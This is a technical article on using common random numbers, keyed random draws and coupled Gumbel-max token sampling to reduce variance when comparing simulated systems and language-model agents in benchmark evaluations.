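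Suppose two versions of a system differ by a small amount h in one setting, and their expected scores differ in proportion to h. The number of runs needed to detect the difference is proportional to the variance of the difference divided by h². Glasserman and Yao compare how the variance behaves as h shrinks:

- With separate draws it stays roughly constant, so halving h quadruples the number of runs needed.
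- With shared draws and outputs that respond continuously, it falls towards zero.
- If the output also never changes by more than a fixed multiple of h in a given run (and that multiple isn't too variable between runs), the variance falls in proportion to h². The number of runs needed then stops growing, however small the difference.

Continuity also explains why the evaluator should use each draw for the same event in both systems, a practice called synchronisation. Suppose one stream generates arrivals and another generates service times in system A, and the evaluator swaps them in system B. Monotonicity alone still guarantees a covariance of at least zero. But as the two systems become more alike, the variance of the estimated difference goes to zero with matched streams, while it stays above some positive level with swapped streams.

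Pass-or-fail scores get only part of this benefit, because a score that changes at all jumps by a full point. With the single shared draw from the opening example, two agents with success rates that differ by h disagree in a fraction h of pairs. The variance is h(1 − h), which falls in proportion to h and not to h². For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate numbers are:

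| Success rates | Runs per agent, shared draw | Runs per agent, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.20 | 71 | 290 |
| 0.30 and 0.29 | 780 | 32,600 |

The smaller difference still takes about eleven times as many pairs to detect, but the saving factor rises from 4 to 42.

Researchers who train robots and other learning systems rely on the same property. *DC-Ada* (2026) describes a method for adapting the sensors of a team of robots, which tries a small change to the current settings and keeps it only if the score improves. The current and changed settings are tested under the same random conditions. The expected benefit of reusing those conditions depends on the change being small enough that the robots behave much as before.

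### What inversion adds

A simulation turns uniform draws into quantities such as service times. Inversion converts a draw U into the service time that a share U of all service times fall below. If service times are exponential with mean m, the formula is −m ln(1 − U). A draw of 0.5 gives the median service time, which is 2.77 minutes for a server with a mean of 4 minutes and 1.39 minutes for a server with a mean of 2.

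Inversion is the only method of sampling from a given distribution that never turns a higher draw into a lower value, so it suits shared draws. When each system's score depends on a single random quantity and rises with it, no other method gives a higher covariance between the scores than inversion with a shared draw.

Inversion also uses exactly one draw for each value, so the same draws go to the same events in both systems. Other methods sometimes reject a value and try again, so one system may use more draws than the other, and their later draws no longer correspond. Inversion isn't always necessary, though. If one server takes exactly twice as long as the other on average and the distributions have the same shape, the program can generate the fast server's times by any method and double them for the slow one, which gives the same relationship between the two sets of times as inversion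 would.

### In what sense the method is optimal

Common random numbers give the highest possible covariance between two simulations' scores under conditions set out by Glasserman and Yao. They assume that the programmer has already decided how each simulation uses its draws, and that the evaluator may link A's first draw only with B's first, A's second only with B's second, and so on. They also assume that both scores rise with every draw and meet a mild continuity condition. Without limits on how draws are used and linked, the claim that common random numbers are the best method has no content, because any joint behaviour of two simulations could in principle come from one shared draw and a suitable pair of formulas.

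Ehrlichman and Henderson (2008), in *Comparing Two Systems Using Gaussian Copulae*, show what can happen without that restriction. A copula is a rule for linking draws that leaves each draw uniform on its own. Using identical draws is one such rule. Gaussian copulas link the draws through correlated normal variables.

In one of their examples, system X returns (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and system Y returns Z₁, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent normal draws with variance 1. Both outputs rise with the draws, so Glasserman and Yao's guarantee applies. The variance of the difference is 2 with separate draws and 0.59 with shared ones. But because both outputs have the same distribution, an evaluator can reduce the variance to zero by setting Y's first draw equal to (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2, which makes the outputs identical in every run. This links Y's first draw with both of X's draws, which the narrower question did not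 allow.

Monotonicity also fails if X succeeds when its draw is between 0.5 and 0.6 and Y succeeds when its draw is between 0.7 and 0.8. The variance of the difference is 0.18 with separate draws, 0.20 with shared draws and 0.15 with the best Gaussian link. Someone who knew these ranges could do better by adding 0.2 to each of X's draws, wrapping round at 1, and giving the result to Y. Y would then succeed exactly when X does.

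In Ehrlichman and Henderson's largest example, a small network with four random quantities, the variance was 5.3 with separate draws, 0.57 with shared draws and 0.28 with the best way of linking the draws that they found. Sharing removed 89% of the variance, and the search for a better link removed half of the rest. Such a search requires many evaluations of both systems and knowledge of what each draw affects. That is feasible for a simulation that takes little compute, but hard to justify when each agent run is expensive.

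### Combining shared and reversed draws

Reversed draws can help when measuring a single system. To estimate A's average more precisely, a researcher can run it once with U and once with 1 − U. Bad luck in one run tends to go with good luck in the other, so the average of the two varies less than it would with independent draws. Simulation researchers call these antithetic runs.

Running both A and B with U and then both with 1 − U combines antithetic variates with shared random numbers. Kleijnen (1975), in *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation*, showed that this combination creates unwanted negative correlations between the two systems. A's run with U becomes negatively correlated with B's run with 1 − U, which adds noise to the difference between A and B.

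The single-draw example shows how much this can matter. Each agent makes two runs, and the table gives the variance of the difference between the two agents' averages.

| Draws | Success rates 0.30 and 0.20 | Success rates 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.185 | 0.248 |
| Antithetic within each agent only | 0.120 | 0.045 |
| Shared between agents only | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Both | 0.040 | 0.090 |

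The combination is slightly better than sharing alone in the left-hand column and twice as bad in the right-hand one. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the agents disagree only when U is between 0.45 and 0.55. If U is in that range, so is 1 − U. The second pair of runs therefore shows the same difference between the agents as the first and adds no information.

Kleijnen likewise found that no option was always best. Kleijnen proposed making pilot runs of both systems, estimating which option gives the lowest variance, and dividing the remaining computer time between the systems accordingly.

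Sharing draws to measure the difference between two agents' scores more precisely makes the estimate of their average less precise. For two scores that each have variance σ² and have correlation ρ, Barton and colleagues give the variance of half the difference as (1 − ρ)σ²/2 and the variance of the average as (1 + ρ)σ²/2. These sum to σ² whatever the correlation, so reducing one variance increases the other by the same amount. Each agent's own score is as precise as before. Sharing draws is therefore still a good choice when the goal is to find out which agent is better.

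### A test in a learned economy

The classical results concern systems with fixed rules. Sharma tested shared seeds in a simulated economy in which the government and 100 households learn their behaviour by trial and error. The government sets taxes and spending in both versions of the economy, and in one it can also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds under each of three goals for the government: raising gross domestic product (GDP), reducing inequality, or a mixture of the two. Each seed controlled the starting conditions, the economic shocks and the randomness in learning.

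The table shows the estimated effect of adding a basic income on two outcomes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (complete equality) to 1, and GDP per head is in units of 100,000. The last column is calculated here from the widths of the intervals.

| Government's goal | Outcome | Correlation | Effect | Paired 95% interval | Independent 95% interval | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
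| GDP | Wealth Gini | 0.681 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 | 3 |
| GDP | GDP per head | 0.917 | 1.5 | −1.7 to 4.7 | −9.2 to 12.1 | 11 |
| Mixture | Wealth Gini | 0.963 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 | 21 |
| Mixture | GDP per head | 0.993 | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 | 101 |
| Equality | Wealth Gini | 0.910 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 | 10 |
| Equality | GDP per head | 0.951 | 2.1 | −1.2 to 5.4 | −12.0 to 16.2 | 18 |

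Sharma also reports intervals for income inequality and for tax as a share of GDP, with saving factors of about 3 to 8. Across all twelve comparisons, every independent interval includes zero, while four of the paired intervals exclude it. One of those four, for income inequality under the mixed goal, barely excludes zero.

The tighter intervals do not support all of Sharma's conclusions. Sharma writes that a basic income reduced both wealth and income inequality under the equality goal, but the estimate for income inequality is a rise of 0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to 0.026.

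Sharma suggests the correlations were so high because learning tends to settle into one of a few types of tax policy, the seed largely decides which one, and adding a basic income only adjusts the policy within that type. As evidence, Sharma reports that the typical difference between the two versions under one seed is 6% to 15% of the typical spread across seeds for GDP per head, and 53% to 67% for wealth inequality.

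These ratios fit the explanation but hardly test it. A difference within seeds that is small compared with the spread across seeds is nearly the same thing as a high correlation, and it would appear even if the policies varied smoothly rather than forming distinct types. A better test would check whether the learned tax policies fall into separate clusters, and whether the two versions usually land in the same cluster when they share a seed.

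The correlations are also uncertain because they were estimated from 22 seeds. The lowest, 0.681, has an approximate 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.86, which corresponds to a saving factor of about 1.6 to 7 when the variances are equal. Sharma also studied only one simulator and one change to it, with the same learning algorithm in both versions. Sharma acknowledges that the results of two algorithms may be much less correlated if they use their seeds for different things.

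### Which conditions a language-model agent meets

Draws that make the environment easier or harder come closest to meeting the theory's conditions. A slow website, an impatient simulated customer or a machine that breaks down will usually hurt both agents, though an early error may push one of them towards a better method. It is reasonable to expect such a draw to affect both agents in the same direction, provided that both meet the event and the software gives them the same draw for it.

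Glasserman and Yao's conditions on the order of events are much harder to satisfy in tests of AI agents. An agent that cancels an order also cancels the delivery that would have followed, and running a test before editing a program leads to a different state from running it afterwards. So their theorem can't guarantee a gain from reusing random numbers, even when the environment's draws are perfectly matched.

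The draws that choose an agent's words do not meet the monotonicity condition. Laying the possible tokens end to end between 0 and 1 is a form of inversion, since a higher draw selects a token further along the list, but the order of the list is unrelated to which token leads to a better answer. A's successful draws may be scattered over many small ranges, and B's over different ones, so the covariance could be positive or negative. If the two models are unrelated, there is no obvious reason for it to be large in either direction.

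Reusing random numbers can help when the two agents are nearly identical, such as two versions of one model after slightly different amounts of training. As their token probabilities converge, the chance that the same random number selects different tokens falls towards zero. For runs of a fixed maximum length, the variance of the difference between their scores does too. A single changed token can turn a success into a failure, so the agents may have to be extremely similar before this helps with a long task, and two models from different companies are far less similar than that.

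Sharma's high correlations are also a poor guide to tests of finished language models. In the tax simulator, the seed controlled training, so a lucky or unlucky start could affect both versions. When an evaluator compares two finished models, the seed affects only what happens during the test.

Kleijnen's pilot runs are therefore more useful here than a general guarantee, but the pilot must be fairly large. If 22 matched pairs show a correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.64, which is too wide to show whether sharing helps. With 100 pairs, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.47.

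## Keeping random draws matched to events in the environment

Evaluators usually start the simulator with the same seed in both runs so that both agents face the same customers or breakdowns. This works until one agent does something the other doesn't. Many simulators take every draw from one generator, in order, so the seed fixes the sequence of numbers but not which event gets which number.

Suppose a simulated shop uses two random draws for each customer. The customer buys if the first draw is below 0.5. The second sets the order size, which is one item if the draw is below 0.5 and three otherwise. The simulator makes both draws even if the customer doesn't buy. Agents A and B charge the same prices, so customers should treat them alike. After the first customer, B asks a supplier for a quote, and the simulator uses a draw to set the discount.

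| Draw | Value | Agent A's run | Agent B's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | Customer 1 buys | Customer 1 buys |
| 2 | 0.18 | Customer 1 takes one item | Customer 1 takes one item |
| 3 | 0.35 | Customer 2 buys | Supplier sets the discount |
| 4 | 0.91 | Customer 2 takes three items | Customer 2 leaves |
| 5 | 0.57 | Customer 3 leaves | No effect (order size for customer 2) |
| 6 | 0.41 | No effect (order size for customer 3) | Customer 3 buys |

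Customer 2 buys only from A and customer 3 buys only from B, although B's request involved neither customer. Every later customer also gets different draws in the two runs.

The average difference between the agents is still unbiased, but the covariance between their results is no longer reliably positive. From the third draw on, the number that sets the size of an order in A's run decides whether a customer buys in B's, so a high number means a large order for A and a lost sale for B. Over a long run, the correlation between the two agents' total sales is about −0.67, and the difference between them has 1.67 times the variance that separate seeds would give. If the programmer had made low numbers mean large orders, the correlation would be +0.67. A second request to the supplier would bring the shift to one whole customer and restore almost all of the original correlation, because these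 customers are interchangeable. The correlation therefore depends on incidental details of the program unrelated to how good the agents are.

An agent can cause the same shift by preventing an event. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the example of an epidemic simulation in which a vaccine protects the first person from infection. The program then skips the draw for that person's incubation period, so the second person's infection depends on the second number in the sequence instead of the third.

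Giving each kind of event its own stream solves part of the problem, and Wright and Ramsay usually found this arrangement best. A separate stream for suppliers would make B's quote harmless. But if B advertises and attracts one extra customer, every later customer still gets the wrong draws. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* uses a single generator and arranges the program so that the generator is in the same state at every comparable point in the two runs. This is feasible with 12 planned interventions but much harder with a language model, which may make any number of requests in any order.

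### Deriving each draw from the event

A more general remedy is to calculate each draw from a description of the event that needs it:

1. Choose one master seed for the pair of runs.
2. Give every random decision a key, made up of the name of the decision, the entity it concerns and the time step. If a decision needs several draws, number them.
3. Put the master seed and the key into a function that scrambles them into a number between 0 and 1. The same input always gives the same number, and different inputs give numbers that look independent.
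4. Use that number for that decision only.
5. Choose a new master seed for the next pair.

As a formula,

**U = g(master seed, decision, entity, time step).**

It does not include the number of earlier draws. Here is the shop again, with one customer a day. The customers' draws have the same values as before to make the comparison easier.

| Decision, entity, day | Draw | Agent A's run | Agent B's run |
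|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, customer 1, day 1 | 0.28 | Buys | Buys |
| Order size, customer 1, day 1 | 0.18 | One item | One item |
| Discount, supplier 1, day 1 | 0.66 | Never calculated | Sets the discount |
| Buy, customer 2, day 2 | 0.35 | Buys | Buys |
| Order size, customer 2, day 2 | 0.91 | Three items | Three items |
| Buy, customer 3, day 3 | 0.57 | Leaves | Leaves |

The supplier now has its own random draw, so B's request for a discount doesn't change the customers' draws. If B uses the discount to cut prices, more customers may buy from B, and that difference in sales will come from B's decision.

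Software for the function in step 3 already exists. Counter-based generators such as Philox and Threefry calculate any number directly from its label without generating the earlier ones. Buffalo and colleagues cite speed tests that compared both with a common ordinary generator. Philox took about twice as long, and Threefry was about 5% faster. Both take negligible time compared with running a language model.

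Buffalo and colleagues also describe a placebo vaccine, which adds random draws to the simulation but cannot affect anyone's health. An evaluator of AI agents could do a similar check by running the same fixed script of actions twice and adding to one run a request that should not affect any customers. If any customer behaves differently, the draws are not matched. Identical results suggest that the draws are matched but do not prove that they are matched everywhere.

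### Savings in simulated populations

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) contains the best measurements of what this matching saves. Its "agents" are simulated people, not AI agents, and they are born, fall ill and die according to fixed rules. The researchers built the method into Starsim, an open-source program for modelling health and disease.

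Starsim handles the whole population at once, so it draws numbers in long lists and has to make sure that each person always gets the number meant for them. It does this in three steps:

- Each decision, such as whether a person becomes infected or how long an illness lasts, has its own stream. The program converts the decision's name into a number and adds it to the master seed.
- At time step k, each stream goes back to its start and jumps ahead k times, so its position depends only on the time. The program may call each stream once per step, though a single call can fetch numbers for everybody.
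- Each person has a slot, which is a fixed place in the list. If the people with slots 0, 5 and 21 have just become infected, the program draws 22 numbers and uses the first, the sixth and the last.

Newborns are harder to match because one run may have more births than the other, and numbering babies in order would shift the numbers of everyone born after the first extra baby. Starsim instead picks a newborn's slot at random, using a draw that belongs to the parent. Two newborns can end up with the same slot and therefore the same random draws. Klein and colleagues write that a wider range of slots makes this very unlikely, which is true of any particular pair of babies but not of a whole population. With 10,000 people at the start and slots numbered up to 100,000, a further 10,000 births would produce about 550 pairs that share a slot. Buffalo and colleagues identify each child by its parent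 and its place in the birth order, which avoids nearly all such clashes.

Some events involve two people, such as one infecting the other. If the program made a draw for each contact in a list, losing one contact would shift the draws for all the later ones. Starsim instead gives each person a number and combines the two people's numbers into a draw for the pair. Klein and colleagues first tried adding the numbers and keeping the fractional part, but in a test of two million random networks of four people, this produced networks with no links too often. Four people form six pairs but have only four numbers, so the six draws can't be fully independent, and the formula has to scramble the numbers well enough that the dependence doesn't matter. A formula that multiplies the two numbers, subtracts one from the other, and combines the two results bit by bit passed the test.

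The researchers compared Starsim with an ordinary single random number generator in three applications. The single generator also used the same seed in both runs of a pair, so the savings are relative to ordinary seed sharing, not separate seeds.

| Application | Change tested | Outcome | Reduction in simulations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after childbirth, 100,000 people | Treatment for 10% of mothers | Maternal deaths | 38-fold |
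| | | Births | 14,000-fold |
| | Treatment for 90% of mothers | Maternal deaths | 3-fold |
| | | Births | 1,800-fold |
| Infection in a fixed network, 10 to 10,000 people | Vaccine for 5% of people | Infections | Over 10-fold, and nearly 30-fold in the smallest population |
| | Vaccine for 90% of people | Infections | About 20% |
| HIV, 10,000 people at the start | Five more years of a male circumcision programme | Infections averted after 5, 20 and 50 years | 24-fold, 2.3-fold and 1.4-fold |
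| | | Deaths averted after 5, 20 and 50 years | 95-fold, 5.7-fold and 1.6-fold |

Matching saves most when the change affects few people or has had little time to spread. The figures for births are enormous because the treatment hardly affects births, so nearly all the difference seen with the single generator was noise. In the HIV application, the savings peaked at roughly 75-fold for infections and 125-fold for deaths about three years after the programmes diverged, then fell as the effects reached most of the population.

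The single generator also sometimes made a treatment that could only help mothers appear to increase deaths, which never happened with matched draws. In the HIV application, a few matched pairs still showed more infections when the programme continued, but this can really happen when people infect one another.

Three applications are not enough to support Klein and colleagues' conclusion that their approach always beats the single generator, and the inventory models in the previous section show that even perfectly matched draws can increase the variance. Among AI agents, a comparison of two versions of a prompt on the same model might show the large savings. Two different models may run a shop differently from the first morning, which makes comparing them more like the test with 90% of the population vaccinated, or the HIV programme after 50 years. It would be more sensible to expect savings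 of between 20% and threefold.

### What agent test software does now

Draws that a simulator makes before the agent's first action stay matched under any method, because the runs have not yet diverged. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use many connected tools, the seed determines at the start which users exist and what permissions they have. *CostBench* (2025), which tests whether agents find the cheapest sequence of tools, derives a seed for each tool from the master seed, the query and the tool's name. Two agents working on the same query therefore face the same costs, whatever order they use the tools in.

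Evaluators can also overlook a source of randomness. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examined a security benchmark in which a hidden seed in the programming language set the order in which the agent saw its tools. For each of seven agents, changing that seed altered between 7 and 59 of the 400 verdicts. When the researchers derived the order from a recorded key instead, changing the hidden seed altered no verdicts. The order itself still affected the verdicts. For one agent, two different keys gave different verdicts in 13.6% of cases, about as often as two hidden seeds had. The evaluator should therefore give both agents the same key and repeat the test with many keys.

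*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for running agents built with different software on the same benchmarks. The library derives each seed from a master seed, the task, the repetition number and a path that names the component (MASEval, *Seeding for Reproducibility*). With master seed 0, the component "tools/weather" gets the seed 1528663065 in the first repetition of "task_1", regardless of how many other components the evaluator adds. The library records all the seeds in the results. It stops with an error if the evaluator passes a seed to a model whose provider doesn't accept one, such as Anthropic.

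These seeds belong to components, not single events. If the weather tool uses its seed to start an ordinary generator, an agent that checks the weather once more than its rival will shift all the later forecasts, just as B's request shifted the customers in the shop. The tool's author still has to key the draws inside the tool, for example by city and date.

MASEval also lets the evaluator choose which components get a new seed in each repetition and which keep the same one. The guide suggests keeping a baseline agent's seed constant while varying the experimental agent's seed. This is a bad way to estimate the difference between them, because the repetitions don't average out the baseline's random variation. Suppose each agent's score has variance v across seeds, the two agents' draws are independent, and the baseline gets the same score every time its seed is reused. After ten repetitions,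 the variance of the average difference is 1.1v, compared with 0.2v if both agents get new seeds each time.

### Fixing the world but not the model

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) compared policies for deciding when an agent should spend an action rechecking what it has been told. They matched the simulated world across policies but left the model's sampling random. The agent uses the language model Qwen3-8B and spends 2,000 steps making journeys and deliveries in a scripted world. It starts with a briefing of 26 facts, which go out of date as paths close and prices change.

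For each seed, the researchers ran the two policies on the same machine. At the start of each run, they recorded a fingerprint of the test software, the list of orders, the schedule of changes in the world and the seed, and they compared only runs whose fingerprints matched. Rerunning a seed reproduces its world but not the agent's exact results, so they counted each seed as one observation, however many tasks it contained.

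In one pair of runs, matching the random draws made an item's specification change at step 641 under both policies. Under a policy of rechecking whatever looked most doubtful, the agent had last checked the item at step 503, used the old value at step 720 and failed. Under the ERRAND policy, which rechecks a fact only when the expected benefit justifies the effort, the agent noticed the new value at step 690 while checking something nearby, and succeeded at step 722.

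Over five seeds, the ERRAND policy succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps and the simpler policy on 61.9%. The paired 95% interval for the lead was 8.6 to 11.4 points, and the standard deviations across seeds were 2.3 and 2.0 points. Together, these figures imply a paired correlation of about 0.87 and a saving factor of about 7. The model's sampling was not matched between the policies, so a correlation that high would have to come from the shared world and machine. But with only five seeds, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99.

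The same limitation affects *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a market simulation whose seeds fix the starting conditions and the order in which agents act, but not what the models write. It therefore describes its paired results as differences between matched set-ups with some sampling noise left in. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for *E-Commerce Bench*, in which agents run online shops for a simulated year and demand follows a fixed formula with a few seeded draws. They attribute any difference in results entirely to the agent's policy. Yet four of their 18 models went bankrupt in some of their five runs but not in others. The models' own sampling is the obvious source of this chance variation, although a language model also writes the suppliers' messages, and its wording varies.

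### When events have no exact match

An event that happens in only one run adds noise to the difference between runs because the other run has no matching draw to cancel it. Keyed draws stop that noise from spreading to other events but cannot remove it. *Common Random Numbers*, a guide to the CompetingClocks simulation library, suggests counting these events. The library records the generator's state each time it schedules an event and reuses that state when the same event comes up in a later run. If many events have no recorded state, sharing random numbers may not help much. An evaluator of AI agents could log every key and calculate the share that appears in both runs. The guide points out that the final test is whether the variance falls.

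New entities can also cause false matches. If A's seventeenth order comes from a school and B's from a restaurant, a key containing "order 17" gives two unrelated events the same draw. A key made from the customer and the date avoids this.

Choosing between the time and a count is harder. Suppose A first writes to a supplier on Monday and B does so on Thursday. They get different draws if the key contains the day, but the same draw if it contains the count, "first message to this supplier". The day is the right choice if the draw represents market conditions or a website that is down for the afternoon, while the count is better if it represents how readily this supplier gives discounts. With a count, one extra message from B changes which later messages correspond, as it does with a single generator, but only for that supplier.

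Random draws matched by time must use the simulated clock, not the number of turns the agent has taken. In Fan and colleagues' one-year simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 took 432 turns to finish and Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. If each model spread its turns evenly over the year, turn 200 would fall in mid-June for Claude and late January for Gemini.

Leaving the time out of the key causes a different problem, because a customer whose draw depends only on their name would make the same choice on every visit. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) replayed old runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, and reset the generator to the same seed, 123, before every recorded interaction. That is reasonable for testing whether a recording can be reproduced, but in a new comparison every interaction would start with the same random number, so lucky and unlucky events would no longer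 average out over the run. Deriving each seed from 123 and the time would solve this.

Sometimes the evaluator has to decide what counts as the same event, because no software can decide this automatically. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient whose appointment is with one health worker in the first run and another in the second. The patient's risk of infection depends on the same draw in both runs if the key identifies the appointment, but on different draws if it identifies the patient and the worker. Using the appointment assumes that the model already accounts for every relevant difference between the workers. For a shop, the equivalent question is whether a customer who finds a different product on sale should keep the same draw.

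The agents' own actions can also change how likely an event is. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the number of orders for a product each hour is drawn from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent arrivals. The average falls when the agent raises the price, and also depends on the shop's rating and how long the product has been listed. A paired test should keep the underlying random number fixed and let the probabilities change.

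Suppose A's price brings in an average of one order an hour, and B charges 20% more, which lowers the average to 0.69 if demand is fairly sensitive to price. The evaluator keys one draw to the product and the hour, and converts it to an order count by inversion. A draw of 0.45 then gives A one order and B none, 0.60 gives each of them one, and 0.80 gives A two and B one. B never gets more orders than A from the same draw. The variance of the difference in orders is 0.21, compared with 1.69 for separate draws, so the saving factor for that hour is about 8.

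Over the year, the two shops' ratings and average orders will drift apart. That drift is partly a real effect of the agents' decisions, and it should affect outcomes through the probabilities. Buffalo and colleagues warn against including such changing quantities in the key. If the shop's rating were part of the key, a single bad review in one run would give every later customer a new draw.

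## Sharing the randomness in the agents' own text sampling

Even when every random draw in the environment matches, the two agents still choose their words by chance. An evaluator who controls the models' sampling software can share that randomness too, by having both models choose their tokens with the same random noise. This is called coupled sampling. It has cut the number of samples needed by up to three quarters for very similar models that give short answers. There is much less reason to expect large savings over a long agent run.

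### Adding noise to every token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then picks one token at random. The method described at the start, which lays the tokens end to end and uses a single draw, is inverse-transform sampling. The Gumbel-max rule instead uses a separate draw for every token:

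**chosen token = argmax over t of [log p(t) + g(t)]**

Here p(t) is the probability of token t, and argmax means the token with the largest sum. The noise g(t) = −log(−log U(t)), where U(t) is a uniform random draw between 0 and 1, follows the standard Gumbel distribution. The rule works like a race in which token t finishes after a random exponential time with mean 1/p(t), so each token finishes first with probability exactly p(t). Sampling this way therefore doesn't change the mix of texts a model writes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) points out that the software can also store the noise and replay it later.

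Suppose an agent's next word is "read", "edit" or "test". Model A gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows the results with two sets of shared noise.

| | read | edit | test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's log-probabilities | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 | |
| B's log-probabilities | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.61 | |
| First noise | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.20 | |
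| A's totals | −0.39 | −0.10 | −1.81 | edit |
| B's totals | −0.62 | 0.18 | −1.81 | edit |
| Second noise | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.50 | |
| A's totals | −0.39 | −0.60 | −2.11 | read |
| B's totals | −0.62 | −0.32 | −2.11 | edit |

The models disagree on the second noise because the totals for "read" and "edit" were close in both. A lemma in *Evolutionary One-Step Generators* (2026) shows more generally that, with shared noise, a small change in the probabilities can change the choice only when the top two totals are nearly tied. With separate noise, even two copies of model A would choose different words 62% of the time.

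The race also gives the exact chance that both models choose token t. If p and q are their probabilities, it is

1 / Σ max(p(s)/p(t), q(s)/q(t)),

where the sum runs over every token s, including t itself. For "read", "edit" and "test" this gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18, so A and B agree 88% of the time, compared with 36% for separate noise.

In this example, the two choices can match at most 90% of the time, however they are linked. The limit is 1 − D, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) proves that with shared Gumbel noise the choices match with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D), which is 82% here.

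### Why a single shared draw is less reliable

Inverse-transform sampling does slightly better than Gumbel-max in this example. If the software lists the words as "read", "edit", "test", a shared draw makes A and B agree 90% of the time. But if the order is "read", "test", "edit", they agree only 80% of the time, because the range for "test" has moved.

This problem can get much worse with a longer list of tokens. Suppose A gives each of twenty tokens a probability of 0.05, while B gives the first token 0.10, the last one zero and the rest 0.05. B's extra 0.05 on the first token shifts the range of draws for each later token by 0.05, the width of one token. The models then pick the same token on only 5% of shared draws, which is no better than with separate draws. With shared Gumbel noise, they pick the same token 91% of the time.

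Gumbel-max avoids the problem because of a property called counterfactual stability. If A picks token t, B can pick a different token s with the same noise only if q(s)/p(s) is larger than q(t)/p(t). In the three-word example, these ratios are 0.8 for "read", 1.33 for "edit" and 1 for "test", so B always picks "edit" when A does. Sampling with a single draw breaks this rule in the twenty-token list, where B picks the second token when A picks the third, although neither token's probability has changed.

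Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, tested how well the property holds in real text. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts, changed one token in each answer, and had the model rewrite everything after it. With two 8-billion-parameter models, reusing the old noise kept the rewritten text closer to the original than drawing new noise did. This was also true when the software discarded the least likely tokens before sampling, a common practice that removes the guarantee of stability.

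### What the theory guarantees

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses shared noise to compare different models. In both its coupled and independent designs, the models answer the same questions, so any saving from sharing noise adds to the saving from sharing tasks.

Their first proposition states that coupling lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two scores. This is correct for each question separately, but they state it for the covariance over a whole benchmark, where it is wrong. That covariance is partly due to both models tending to fail the same questions, and testing them on the same questions already removes that part from the variance of the difference. For example, two copies of a model that always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest have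 a covariance of 0.25, but coupling them doesn't reduce the variance of the difference, because their scores never differ even without coupling.

The second proposition covers questions with two possible one-token answers. If both models give each answer a nonzero probability and the sampling method has counterfactual stability, coupling always lowers the variance. The better model on a question is then right whenever the weaker one is, as with the single shared draw in the earlier examples.

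The third proposition allows any one-token answer, with exactly one correct, and requires Gumbel-max. It guarantees a lower variance if the two models' probabilities are close enough on every question, but the proof doesn't establish how close is close enough.

In fact, the models do not need to be similar for this result. More noise on the correct token can only help either model, and more noise on any other token can only hurt. Both scores therefore respond in the same direction to every draw, which is the monotonicity condition from Glasserman and Yao's theory. If A is right with probability p and B with probability q, the race formula shows that both are right with probability at least

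pq / (p + q − pq),

compared with pq for separate noise. When each model is right half the time, that means a correlation of at least 1/3 on the question.

The guarantee covers only one-token answers. In a longer answer, two models that start with different words may need different words next, so the same noise can help one model and hurt the other.

### The measured savings

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested six Llama models. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were quantised copies of the largest, which store its weights with fewer bits. They ran each question with ten seeds at a temperature of 0.7, then repeated the tests with Qwen and Mistral models. The last column gives the share of pairs among eight Qwen models for which coupling saved at least 10% of the samples.

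| Benchmark | Form of answer | Llama models | Qwen pairs saving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, college computer science questions | One letter, A to D | 40% fewer samples for 1B against 3B, up to 75% for very similar models | About 40% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | One number | Savings for similar models, none for other pairs | About 61% |
| HumanEval, programming | A short program | Savings for similar models, none for other pairs | About 32% |

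Savings of 40% and 75% correspond to saving factors of about 1.7 and 4. In the harder cases, where the models were very different, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and coupling made no difference.

Coupling saves the most on the multiple-choice test, where it is least needed. When the answer is one letter, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can read off the probability of the correct letter, which removes all the sampling noise from both scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this for questions with two options, and the same is true with four. HumanEval is the closest of the three tests to an agent's work, and coupling saved less than 10% there for most Qwen pairs.

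Coupling requires no extra computation, but both models must use the same vocabulary so that the software can give each token the same noise in both. Small differences are manageable. For example, one Mistral version had 768 control tokens that its predecessors lacked. These were irrelevant to the test, so the researchers gave them zero probability in the older models. For very different vocabularies, they suggest converting both models into ones that write one character at a time, but the conversion relies on approximations that could change which model does better. Coupling is therefore most practical for versions of one model, such as successive training checkpoints, a quantised copy, or the same model with two prompts.

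### How coupling changes win rates

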